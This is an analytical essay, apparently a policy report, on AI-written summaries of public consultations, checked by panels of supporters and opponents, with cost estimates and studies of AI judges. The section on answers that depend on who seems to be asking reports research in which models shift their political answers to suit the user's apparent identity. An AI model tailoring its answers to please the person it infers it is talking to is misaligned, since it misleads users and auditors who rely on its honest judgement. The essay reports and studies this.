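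Critics have mostly objected to the machine's effect on democratic debate. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions alone. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's similar argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. A two-sided panel could avoid part of this problem, since its members could meet and argue, and would only have to agree that the summary described their disagreement correctly.

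Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different concern in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suspected that participants trusted the system partly because they thought it was objective, and that they may have trusted it because they misunderstood how it worked. Participants did know that an algorithm wrote the group statements. Panel members could make the same mistake about a summary if officials presented it as the product of a neutral tool.

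### From five opinions to a thousand

Tessler's team repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions in 2023. The results were similar, but the discussions again took place in small groups. The follow-up paper warns that statements written to win endorsement from much larger groups might be short and bland. It also acknowledges that people would find it hard to check even a statement based on 1,000 opinions, for example to see whether the model had invented some of them.

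It proposes working in stages. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally combine the ten results. People could inspect the text at every stage, which would help a panel that can't read every submission.

But rare opinions can get lost in small groups. If 5% of the thousand hold a view and everyone is seated at random, about 60 tables will have nobody who holds it, about 31 will have one person, and about nine will have two or more. Under the Schulze method, the rest of the table can easily outvote a lone dissenter, so the view could disappear from most of the statements before anyone combined them. In a consultation, officials could reduce this risk by keeping a separate list of rare arguments, as the British transport department's tool does.

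### 4,500 people rate 750 summaries

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* later tested summaries of much larger groups, using a new dataset called DeliberationBank. The dataset contains 3,000 opinions on ten questions about American life and policy, with 300 people answering each question. Five were yes-or-no questions on subjects such as tariffs and refugees, and five were open-ended questions on subjects such as tipping. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries from samples of different sizes.

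Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, six for each one. They first wrote their own opinion on the question. They then scored the summary from 1 to 5 on four points:

| Measure | What the rater had to judge |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | How far the summary reflects the rater's own view |
| Informativeness | How much useful information it gives |
| Neutrality | Whether it is balanced and unbiased |
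| Policy approval | Whether policymakers should use it to make decisions |

The last question is close to the one a two-sided panel would have to answer. However, the researchers did not group the raters by party or report whether supporters and opponents of a policy scored the same summary differently. Using the raters' written opinions to sort them by position on the yes-or-no questions could show which kinds of summary both sides rate highly, but six raters per summary are too few to replace a panel. Even on a question that divided the public equally, about 22% of summaries would by chance have at most one rater from one of the sides.

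None of the four measures tests accuracy. The raters had not contributed any of the 3,000 opinions and did not read them before judging the summaries. A summary could therefore get a low score for representativeness because the rater held an opinion that nobody in the sample had expressed.

### Eighteen models and the opinions they neglected

The researchers used these ratings to train an AI judge, then had it score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 Mini came first with an average of 0.622, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, came last with 0.550. The researchers had rescaled the ratings, so these scores correspond to about 4.0 and 3.4 on the original five-point scale. The models differed least on neutrality, where their scores were within about 0.02 of each other. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

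Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but not much after that. This matters for consultations with tens of thousands of responses, although the British tools partly avoid the problem by sorting responses into themes before anyone writes a summary.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented those who said yes less well than those who said no. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs, or about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale, and around 0.02 on AI.

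The researchers also used software to find answers that were unusual in content. Across all ten original questions, these scored about 0.036 lower than other answers, or 0.3 points on the five-point scale. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the difference was only 0.001, so chance does not explain the gap. However, some gap is expected because a short summary can't include every rare argument.

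The groups picked out by the two methods overlapped by less than 10%. One person who felt in the minority wrote that more data was needed to know whether tariffs would help, which is not an unusual opinion. One person who did give an unusual answer argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race.

Neither group is the same as the smaller side of a dispute. On tariffs, the software looked for unusual answers separately among supporters, opponents and people in between, so it found them in all three. The results therefore show that models underrepresent uncommon opinions, but not that they favour the larger side over the smaller one.

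The researchers also tested whether an opinion's place in the list affected how well the summary reflected it. They gave two models either 500 or 1,000 comments on each of the two questions and found no consistent trend from the start of the list to the end. Their introduction mentions "order bias" as a finding, but the detailed results do not support it. The study of European Parliament debates, however, found that models neglected people who spoke in the middle. Long speeches that respond to one another may be harder to treat equally than short, separate comments, or the result may depend on the model. Shuffling the responses, as the transport department's tool does, is still an easy precaution.

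### How closely AI judges match human ratings

A government could avoid recruiting a panel if an AI judge could predict what each side would think of a summary. The DeliberationBank researchers tested this by giving language models the same material and instructions as the human raters. They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

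No off-the-shelf model had a correlation above 0.4 with the human ratings on any of the measures. With five examples of human ratings, GPT-5's correlation rose to 0.42 on representativeness but was only 0.12 on informativeness. A much smaller model that the researchers trained as a judge did better, with an overall correlation of about 0.48. It took 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most of the large models took more than eight.

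These figures somewhat understate how good the judges are, because each human score came from one person, and people differ in ways that no judge could predict. Averages are easier to predict. When the researchers ranked the five models that had written the original summaries, the trained judge's ranking had an overall correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking. But with only five models, a random ranking would do at least that well about 12% of the time.

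The trained judge's greater weakness is that it did not transfer well to new subjects. When the researchers tested it on two questions that were not in its training data, about phones in schools and flexible working, its correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. They also trained GPT-4.1, a much larger model, on the same ratings, and its highest correlation on the new questions was 0.16.

The judge was trained on hundreds of human ratings for each of its ten questions. Almost every consultation is about a new subject, so a government that wanted similar results would have to collect new ratings each time, from many more people than would sit on a panel of twenty.

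### Simulated partisans

A government could instead ask a model to play a member of each side. In the headline experiments by Feroz and Kunst, simulated Republicans poorly predicted how real ones would respond, even though the researchers had matched them to the human participants on attitudes as well as age, gender and race. The model that played them in the first experiment had also reworded the headlines, so it was in effect predicting how well its own rewording would work.

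| Effect of milder wording (seven-point scales) | Real Republicans | Simulated Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 |
| Trust in the headline | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| Sense that it tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 |
| Willingness to consider its perspective | +0.04 | +0.29 |

The effects were all statistically significant for simulated participants, but none were for real people. Results were much the same with five other models. Real participants also trusted a headline far more if they had already seen the topic in the news, while simulated participants' trust was barely higher in that case.

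When another 100 conservatives saw the original headline and the milder version side by side, they rated the milder one slightly less biased, at 59 out of 100 compared with 63. Apparently people could notice the change when they looked for it, but it did not make them trust the headline.

In a second experiment, with more thorough rewriting, all six models predicted that people with a strong political identity would respond most, but the real participants showed no such pattern. This error is a particular problem when predicting how a panel would vote, because many members would have strong political identities and a few of them could decide the outcome.

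### Different judges, different verdicts

Another option is to ask a model directly whether a text is neutral, but the answer depends heavily on the model. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared Wikipedia's articles about 1,394 politicians with those in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Four models, all given the same definition of neutrality, rated every article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

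| AI judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | 84.1% | 89.7% |

A government that published only summaries its AI judge rated neutral would reject three-quarters of texts like these if the judge were Claude, and about one in eight if it were DeepSeek. The four models gave exactly the same rating only 24% of the time. The study had no human ratings for comparison, so it can't show which judge was right.

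The judges set very different standards for neutrality, but all of them found Grokipedia more biased than Wikipedia, including Grok, which had written Grokipedia. Their agreement doesn't prove that Grokipedia is more biased, because they may share some biases. But it does suggest that AI judges are more reliable for comparing texts than for deciding whether one text is good enough.

### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

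A model's political answers can also change with what it is told about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to disagree. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the 500 most partisan questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

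On the researchers' main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. This may be partly because the answers already leaned left and had less room to move further left. The models may also have treated an unidentified user as someone on the left. When the researchers asked them what the unidentified user wanted to hear, they chose the answer more popular among Democrats 75% of the time. Models' explanations of their own answers aren't always reliable, so this is only suggestive.

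The study tested opinions on policy, and a model might be less easily swayed when it judges a summary. But the finding is a warning for officials who ask an AI judge to review their own ministry's draft. If the instructions reveal who wrote the draft or what the ministry hopes to do, the model may lean towards the verdict the official seems to want. Asking it to answer "as a Conservative" wouldn't solve the problem, since it would then give its idea of what a Conservative would like to hear. Officials could check for this by repeating the request with different descriptions of the user and seeing whether the verdict changes.

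Even an accurate prediction would not fully replace a panel, because people also need a reason to trust the summary. Green defends the use of partisan election workers partly by arguing that voters trust a count more when their own side has watched it. A campaign group that lost a consultation would have little reason to accept a summary just because a model predicted that people like its members would approve of it.

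### Useful work for AI judges

AI judges could help officials choose which drafts to put before a panel. A model can write twenty versions of a summary in minutes, and no panel would want to read them all. Officials could have models from several companies compare the drafts in pairs, without telling the models who wrote them or why, and pass on the three or four that did best. The panel would still decide, so a poor choice by the AI judges would waste some time but could not by itself get a slanted text approved. Officials should also send the panel a few drafts chosen at random, to test whether the AI judges are rejecting versions that people would prefer.

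AI models could also help reviewers check a summary against the submissions when there are 50,000, too many for people to check alone. In the follow-up to the Habermas Machine study, Tessler's team cites a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found more flaws in summaries when a model suggested criticisms. A panel could use a model to search for submissions that contradict a sentence in the summary and for arguments that the summary leaves out. Each criticism should come with the submission number and the relevant passage, so that a reviewer from either side could look it up.

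A false alarm would then take up a minute or two of a reviewer's time. An argument the model missed would be harder to discover, because reviewers would get no warning about it. This is another reason for reviewers to start with their own random sample of submissions.

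## What reviewers from both sides can miss

A two-sided panel catches an error if at least one side can see it and has a reason to complain. Any other error is a shared blind spot. The UK's 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping provides several examples. The government proposed banning shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, and asked about restrictions on vapes. Its official summary, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), covers the 27,921 responses left after officials excluded the machine-generated ones. Officials grouped individuals' written answers with topic modelling, an older statistical method that looks for words the answers share, and then named the themes themselves. They did not use a large language model.

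### People who belong to neither side

A Conservative government proposed the tobacco rule, and a Labour government passed it into law in April 2026. The rule was opposed by 32.2% of the respondents who answered the question about it. Many of them objected to government overreach or expected the black market to grow. A panel of loyal Conservative and Labour reviewers might not have included anyone who shared these views, just as Michigan's cross-party rule gave Black voters in Detroit no vote of their own.

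In the United States, a panel of Democrats and Republicans would also leave out many people who belong to neither party. Gallup found that 45% of American adults called themselves independents in 2025, compared with 27% for each party. Most independents say they lean towards one party when asked, and only about 10% of adults lean towards neither. The panel would therefore exclude about a tenth of adults if officials let leaners represent a party, and nearly half if they didn't.

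Defining the sides by people's positions on the issue would have put opponents of the tobacco rule on the panel, but a single consultation can contain many issues. This one had 27 boxes for written answers, and 63.2% of respondents backed the tobacco rule while 79.6% backed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% of them supported the vape restrictions but not the tobacco rule, so they would have been on different sides for different parts of the summary.

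The answer to a single question can also be a poor guide to someone's side. Some respondents agreed that shops would need new warning notices if the tobacco rule became law, but added that they opposed the rule. If officials had assigned sides by that answer, they would have counted these opponents as supporters.

Other respondents wanted an exemption for shisha because of its cultural importance to some groups. A panel divided into supporters and opponents would have put them with people who objected to the whole rule on principle, though the two might have had little in common. The larger group of opponents could then have accepted a summary that left out shisha.

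One remedy is to add seats for people in neither camp. Michigan's experience suggests that being unaffiliated isn't enough, since all five unaffiliated commissioners voted for both maps that judges later struck down. An extra seat would be more useful if it went to someone with a known stake, such as a respondent who had written about shisha. Officials could find candidates by grouping similar submissions, as Mahajan did in his audit of the Canadian summary.

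Giving every such group a veto would make deadlock more likely. If each group independently had an 80% chance of accepting a summary, two groups would both accept it 64% of the time, but four would all accept it only 41% of the time. The groups would also have more chances to trade favours by accepting each other's preferred wording in return for their own.

A published dissent, as in Michigan, would protect a small group without giving it a veto. The shisha reviewer could explain in a paragraph that the summary had presented a request for an exemption as opposition to the whole rule. But a minister may not read the dissent, particularly if the same side attaches one to every summary. Dissent also would not help when everyone on the panel shares the same mistaken belief, because nobody would notice the problem.

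### False beliefs that both sides share

Politicians of both parties can be wrong about the public in the same direction. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) collected 3,765 surveys from American politicians in 2012 and 2014. Their main survey covered 1,858 sitting state legislators and candidates for state legislatures. The researchers asked politicians to estimate support for various policies in their own districts and compared these estimates with the districts' actual opinion, which they calculated from a large academic survey of voters and non-voters.

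On average, both Republican and Democratic politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were. The error was largest on gun control, at more than 20 percentage points. Republicans were further off, including when the researchers compared politicians from the same district. Even in districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average thought their constituents opposed it by three to one. Democrats underestimated conservative support on only one issue, religious exemptions from birth control policy, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Elite Misperceptions*.

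The politicians knew a good deal about their districts. Those in more conservative districts correctly expected more conservative opinions, but almost all the estimates were too conservative. Wishful thinking can't fully explain this, because Democrats had no obvious reason to imagine that their constituents disagreed with them.

Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians had been hearing from an unrepresentative group of people. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. In earlier decades, when this difference was absent, the researchers found no similar bias in politicians' estimates. This evidence is only suggestive, but the explanation matters for consultations because their responses also come mainly from people who choose to speak up.

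The finding extends beyond the United States. For *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and most overestimated how conservative the public was. According to The Conversation's *Politicians believe voters to be more conservative than they really are*, the politicians came from parties ranging from the radical left to the radical right, and the questions covered subjects such as pensions, euthanasia and immigration.

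These studies tested politicians rather than panel members, and the American surveys are more than ten years old. Broockman and Skovron themselves say that the bias could shrink or change direction as different groups become more active. But a simple example shows why adding an opposing side doesn't correct a shared error. Suppose that each side's estimate is

estimate = true figure + shared error + error towards its own view.

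If 40% of people hold a conservative position, a shared error adds 15 points to both sides' estimates, and each side leans 5 points towards its own view, then conservatives will estimate 60% and liberals 50%. By arguing, they may discover the 10-point difference and settle on 55%, but they won't discover the shared error, because the true figure is lower than either estimate.

A false belief about public opinion could make a wrong summary look plausible to a panel, though it would not necessarily spoil the panel's work, which is to judge what respondents said. If an AI tool overstated the number of conservative submissions, reviewers who expected conservative opinions would have less reason to check. They might also accept "the public" in a summary where "respondents" would be correct. In the vaping consultation, only 248 of the 27,025 individual respondents (0.9%) were aged 13 to 17, compared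 with 5.8% of the population, although young people's vaping was one of the main subjects. People aged 75 or above made up 2.4% of respondents and 8.7% of the population.

Officials could put the results of a representative opinion poll beside the consultation figures, along with a table showing who responded. They could also ask reviewers to estimate the main percentages before seeing them. If both sides were wrong in the same direction, officials would know which parts of the summary to check more closely.

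However, pollsters can only ask about arguments that somebody has already thought of, and a poll's sponsor may have an interest in the answer. The vaping summary cites a poll by YouGov and the anti-smoking charity ASH in which 75% of adults in England supported the government's "smokefree ambition". Someone could support that ambition and still oppose the rule the government proposed.

### Omissions that cost neither side anything

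A summary can omit some arguments without hurting either side. In the tobacco consultation, respondents suggested that the new warning notices should be accessible and that trading standards, the local service that enforces sales rules, should help to design them. The official summary mentions both ideas. If officials had dropped them, neither supporters nor opponents of the tobacco rule would have lost an argument for their side. Shopkeepers and customers who had trouble reading the notices would have been the most likely to care.

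The DeliberationBank results on tariffs suggest that AI tools leave out unusual arguments from all sides, and reviewers in the British benefits test found substantive points that no theme covered. Neither study shows how many of the missing points would have mattered to a minister, or how many a two-sided panel would have restored.

The format of a summary can make such omissions harder to see. For most questions, the vaping summary gives exact percentages for the tick-box answers but only lists the "main themes" of the written ones. Officials had counted how often each theme appeared in responses from organisations, so they could have published those counts. Without them, a reader can't tell how many people raised each theme.

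A coverage check like Mahajan's would help because it doesn't depend on either side having a motive to complain, although somebody would still have to decide whether a missing argument was important. Forged submissions would also distort the results. If a thousand of them made the same invented argument and the summary left it out, they would all score badly, and officials might then add the argument. Screening for forgeries therefore needs to come before the coverage check.

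Giving each reviewer a different random sample would make rare arguments easier to find. Suppose an argument appears in 0.5% of submissions. If all twenty members of a panel read the same 120 submissions, there is a 55% chance that none of them will see it. If each member reads a different 120, they will see it about twelve times in total.

Reviewers would need a reason to mention a missing argument that neither side has adopted. Officials could require each reviewer to name one argument from their sample that the summary left out, whichever side it helped. Some suggestions would be trivial, and campaigners might name only arguments that helped their own side. An extra reviewer with no stake in the dispute could review the suggestions and argue for including those that neither side had adopted.

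### Forged submissions

A summary can also be faithful to submissions that are fake. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes research published in *Tobacco Control* by Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath. They examined the vaping consultation, in which the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) had identified 76% of responses as fraudulent, using the department's published reports and information it released under the Freedom of Information Act.

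According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the fake responses consisted only of multiple-choice selections, and nearly all answered just three questions. Maani and Gilmore calculated that if DHSC had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes. They seem to have counted everyone who did not support the restrictions as an opponent, so the figure may be slightly too high.

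Press reports called the senders AI bots. The study doesn't identify the technology, and a simple program could have ticked the boxes. Maani and Gilmore could not determine who was responsible. They thought the scale and consistency of the responses suggested a coordinated campaign, and noted that the tobacco industry had tried before to influence consultations with large numbers of submissions.

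A two-sided panel might have noticed something wrong if it had read a random sample of 120 of all the submissions DHSC received, because about 92 of them would have had nearly identical answers and no written comments. But if officials had given the panel only written comments, as they might when asking it to review a summary of arguments, the panel would not have seen the fake responses, which would still have counted in the percentages. The AI could have summarized the written comments accurately, and the panel could have approved that summary alongside a false headline figure.

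Supporters of the restrictions would have had good reason to question an 81% majority against the restrictions, but they would have had difficulty proving it was false. DHSC detected the fake responses partly because they did not follow the path a person would take through the survey. Reviewers reading only the text of a submission could not see that path, or the submission's timing and IP address.

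Forgers can now use AI to write thousands of different comments, which would make the text even less useful as evidence. *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions*, a survey about a long-burning hangar fire in California, attracted many bots whose written answers made sense, so the researchers had to look for other signs, such as several surveys starting at exactly the same time. A forger could also write convincing comments for both sides of a dispute, perhaps to add a demand that would benefit a company. Each side might welcome the extra support and have no reason to ask where it came from.

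Screening submissions before anyone summarises them is the obvious remedy, and it worked in this case, but outsiders could not check DHSC's decisions. The department refused Maani and Gilmore's first request, for all the responses, because of the cost. It then refused to release technical and demographic data about the fake responses, citing exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It eventually gave them only the content of the responses. Secrecy makes it harder for forgers to learn how to avoid detection, but it also means both sides have to trust the ministry that made the proposal.

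As a compromise, each side could nominate a technical expert to check a random sample of the excluded submissions in confidence and report any that looked genuine. Officials could also publish the main percentages with and without the excluded responses, so that everyone could see how much the screening changed them.

Screening becomes much more contentious when real people send organised responses. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reports that 26% of individual e-cigarette users' responses to an Australian consultation contained template text from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry. A person who copies a template may still believe every word of it, so deleting the submission would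 silence a real respondent. But counting it as an independent argument could make a campaign look like a spontaneous movement. A summary could report the argument once and state how many people used the template.

Even the evidence of coordination can be disputed. The French anti-smoking site Génération Sans Tabac reports that a group called Impact Unfiltered found fraudulent contributions to an EU consultation on tobacco tax. An opinion piece in The Critic objects that the group relied on phrases such as "harm reduction" and "illicit trade", which people had used long before the consultation. Reviewers from opposing sides would probably have the same argument, so officials should agree the screening rules with them before submissions arrive.

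Disclosure rules can identify some interests without excluding anyone. The vaping consultation asked all respondents about links to the tobacco industry, and 307 disclosed them. The government reported their views separately but did not consider them when making policy, because an international treaty requires it to protect health policy from the tobacco industry. The consultation did not directly ask about links to the vaping industry. Maani and Gilmore recommend stronger screening and clearer questions about conflicts of interest, but a forger can easily lie about both identity and funding.

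Stricter checks would also keep some genuine respondents away. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos warned that every barrier to bots makes it harder for real people to take part. Smaller public bodies may not be able to afford good screening. In Black (2026), *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, a Welsh councillor quotes the researchers' warning that consultations with fewer resources may be at greater risk.

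### Would neutral experts do better?

Neutral experts would do some of this work better than partisans. DHSC officials found the fake responses before publishing any results, using technical information that an ordinary reviewer would struggle to interpret. Experts could also run a coverage check without caring which side an omitted argument helped.

But people who try to be impartial can still misjudge public opinion. The Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes research by Alexander Furnas, who found that government officials, lobbyists and media figures all thought the public agreed with them more than it did. If a panel of experts held similar political views, its members could all make this mistake in the same direction, and no one would contradict them. In the earlier example, the panel would have only the conservatives' estimate of 60% or only the liberals' estimate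 of 50%. Reviewers from opposing sides would at least discover the 10-point difference, but would miss the 15-point error they shared.

A government could have specialists screen the submissions and measure how well the summary covers them before a panel from both sides reviews its wording. Panel members should be able to question the specialists and ask for extra checks, since the specialists' choices would determine which submissions the panel saw. Some errors would still get through, particularly if the specialists and both sides found the same false result plausible.

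## A worked example of one panel, with its costs and acceptance rules

In this invented example, a government consults on charging drivers to enter a city centre and has 50,000 responses left after specialists remove the fake ones. Officials sort these with an AI tool and write a summary for the minister, which a panel of supporters and opponents of the charge then reviews. To set up the panel, the government has to decide how many people to recruit, what they will read and how they will vote.

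| Feature | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Text under review | 1,000 words, plus a table of theme counts |
| Reviewers | 10 supporters and 10 opponents, drawn at random from respondents |
| First session | Half a day online |
| Reading | 15 random responses each, plus 5 that AI models disagreed about |
| Acceptance rule | Yes-or-no vote, with at least 6 approvals out of 10 on each side |
| Revision | One redraft, then a two-hour session and a second vote |
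| Disputes | One adjudicator for one day |

The summary is short enough to review in half a day. Reviewers would read their sample of responses before the summary, to limit anchoring.

### What the panel would cost

Consult sorted the water review's responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government puts the cost of 75,000 days of manual analysis at £20 million, or about £267 a day. At that rate, assuming a 7.4-hour working day, the checks cost about £790, bringing the total to about £1,030.

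DSIT says manual analysis costs up to £100,000 per consultation and that Consult is 400 times cheaper. That ratio is close to £100,000 divided by £240, so it appears to leave out the time spent on checks. Including that time lowers the ratio to about 97. The £100,000 is also a maximum, and DSIT's figures of £20 million a year and about 500 consultations imply an average of £40,000.

Sorting is only part of the work. The water review's staff also read stakeholders' submissions by hand. When DSIT used the same software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, officials still had to read them all to write the full report, according to *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's page of evaluations.

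Panel members in this example are paid at rates from the Medical Research Council, which funds health research in Britain and often asks members of the public for advice. Its *Guidance on payment for public partners* sets £82.50 for half a day including preparation, £27.50 an hour for shorter tasks, and £5 per online meeting for internet costs. The adjudicator gets the daily fee of a judge in the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions. That fee is £656.14 in the UK government's *Judicial Daily Sitting Fees* for 2026.

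| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, first session | 20 × £82.50 | £1,650 |
| Reviewers, second session | 20 × 2 hours × £27.50 | £1,100 |
| Internet costs | 20 × 2 meetings × £5 | £200 |
| Adjudicator | 1 day × £656.14 | £656 |
| Redrafting the summary | 2 staff days × £266.67 | £533 |
| Recruiting and running the panel | 10 staff days × £266.67 | £2,667 |
| Sorting by three more AI models | 3 × £240 | £720 |
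| **Total** | | **£7,526** |

The rates for people's time are real, but the amounts of time are guesses, and so is the assumption that each extra model would cost as much as Consult. Staff time for recruiting and running the panel is the largest item and the least certain. If it took 30 staff days instead of 10, the total would be about £12,900.

At £7,526, the panel would cost about seven times as much as running and checking Consult, but less than a tenth of the most expensive manual analysis. Comparing it with the cost of a whole consultation is more realistic. The Department for Transport assumes that a medium-sized consultation, with about 15,000 responses, costs £80,000 to £100,000, and estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of this. The work that people still do would then cost £24,000 to £50,000, and a panel would add 15% to 31% to that cost.

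Panels for all of the UK's roughly 600 consultations a year would cost about £4.5 million, nearly a quarter of the £20 million that the government hopes to save. Most consultations are not controversial enough to need a panel. A government could reserve panels for the few that divide the public and where a slanted summary could affect the decision.

### How many responses the reviewers must read

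The *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) found that Consult struggled to identify missing themes when it was evaluated in Scotland. The panel would have to look for missing themes in the original responses.

Suppose that 1% of respondents, or 500 people, say the charge would stop them visiting a relative in hospital. Each randomly drawn response has a 99% chance of not mentioning this, so the chance of finding it at least once in n responses is

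1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This reaches 95% at n = 299. Twenty reviewers can cover that many if each reads a different 15 responses, 300 in total. Officials who used the transport department's tool took an average of 160 minutes to review themes against 100 responses, with a range of 45 minutes to five hours. At the average speed, 15 responses would take 24 minutes.

| Share of respondents with the view | Responses needed for a 95% chance | Per reviewer | Reading time at the average speed |
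|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 15 | 24 minutes |
| 0.5% | 598 | 30 | 48 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 | 4 hours |

A panel would need almost the same size of sample from 500,000 responses as from 50,000, so the cost of reading barely rises as consultations grow. But in half a day, the panel couldn't reliably find a view held by only 50 of the 50,000 people.

The 95% figure is the whole panel's chance of finding one view. Each side would read only 150 responses, so the chance that at least one supporter, for example, reads the hospital argument is 78%. If there were ten separate views of this size, the panel would have only about a 60% chance of finding them all, and would need to read about 525 responses, or 27 per reviewer, to raise that to 95%. Reviewers also have to notice that the argument is missing from the summary. If they notice only half the time, the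 panel's chance of catching a single omitted view falls from 95% to 78%.

A plain random sample can also fail when campaigns supply most of the responses. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns. A random sample of 300 would include only about 11 responses from everyone else, a group that includes the regulators and water companies. A point made by 1% of that group would have about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample. About six of the 300 would be copies of one template from the campaign group WildFish.

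Officials could instead draw 150 responses from campaigns and 150 from other respondents, and include each template only once, with a note of how many people sent it. The chance of finding a point made by 1% of the other respondents would then rise to 78%. But the sample would no longer show how common each view was, so reviewers would need the counts for that.

People who respond several times would also be more likely to appear in the sample. The researcher Chris Schmitz suggests letting each citizen "say one thing" to stop people from flooding consultations (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). Officials who can't verify identities well enough for that could at least group responses by sender and draw senders at random.

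### Using disagreement between models to find hard cases

Most of the 300 responses would be easy to classify. Officials could find the difficult ones by having several AI models classify all 300, then direct reviewers to those on which the models disagree.

In *When Models Disagree* (2026), Najera, Moon and colleagues tried this on 1,260 public comments to the US Department of Agriculture, which had proposed requiring shops that accept food benefits to stock a wider range of staple foods. Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium) classified each comment as supporting or opposing the rule and identified its main argument. They described the argument in their own words in one test and chose from 17 categories that nutrition researchers had drawn up in another.

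| Result for each comment | Models' own words | Fixed categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four models chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

When the models used their own words, each correctly identified support or opposition in 93% to 96% of a human-labelled sample. An official who checked only these results would have thought the models interchangeable, even though they almost never agreed on the main argument.

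Najera and colleagues argue that the fixed categories suppressed disagreement without resolving it, which is partly true. A convenience store worker wrote that the rule would be hard on shops and that perishable food would spoil. GPT labelled this a burden on small stores and Gemini labelled it wasted stock. Both were right, and a summary that used only one label would omit one of the worker's arguments. But some of the disagreement was only about wording. One comment counted as having four different themes, although its labels included "Reduced Access", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access", which may mean the same thing. Fixed categories would therefore be a better basis for choosing what reviewers read, because without them nearly every response would qualify for review.

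Disagreement about which side a respondent is on should get the most attention. Gemini classified one comment as opposing the rule, while the other three models classified it as supportive. A two-sided panel would care about such cases because they change the count for each side.

With fixed categories, 21% of the comments were hard cases, meaning that the models disagreed about whether the comment expressed support or opposition, or that it produced at least three themes. The same rate in the driving consultation would mean more than 10,000 hard cases, far too many to read. Officials could draw 100 of them at random, five for each reviewer, and take more from the cases where the models disagreed about support. At the average speed, this would add eight minutes to each reviewer's reading, although hard cases would probably take longer. Officials should tell reviewers which responses came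 from this group, because these responses could otherwise make respondents as a whole seem more confused than they were.

Some disagreement comes from poor models rather than difficult responses. Using the fixed categories, the best model matched the human choice of theme 70% of the time and the worst only 41%. The study also allowed only one theme per comment. Consult and the transport department's tool allow several, which would remove disputes like the one about the convenience store. The study covered a single technical rule, so the rates could be quite different for a charge on drivers.

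Asking a single model how confident it is would be cheaper, but when the transport department tried something similar, the model reported almost complete confidence in every classification that officials tested, including those that people considered wrong. The department suggests that disagreement among its models could identify responses that need expert attention. Adding models from other companies should reveal more of the mistakes that the department's own models share.

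Even four models from different companies can agree and be wrong. Najera and colleagues also had a person label 40 of the comments, then showed that person the models' labels. The person changed 21 labels. Twelve of the new labels used an idea that a model had already suggested, and nine introduced an idea that no labeller had suggested in the first round. This suggests that rereading a comment alongside several interpretations can lead to new ones. It doesn't show that people outperform models, because only one person took part and there was no test of whether the new labels were better. The panel would still need its random sample, because responses on which all the models make the same mistake would never be flagged.

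### How the acceptance rules compare

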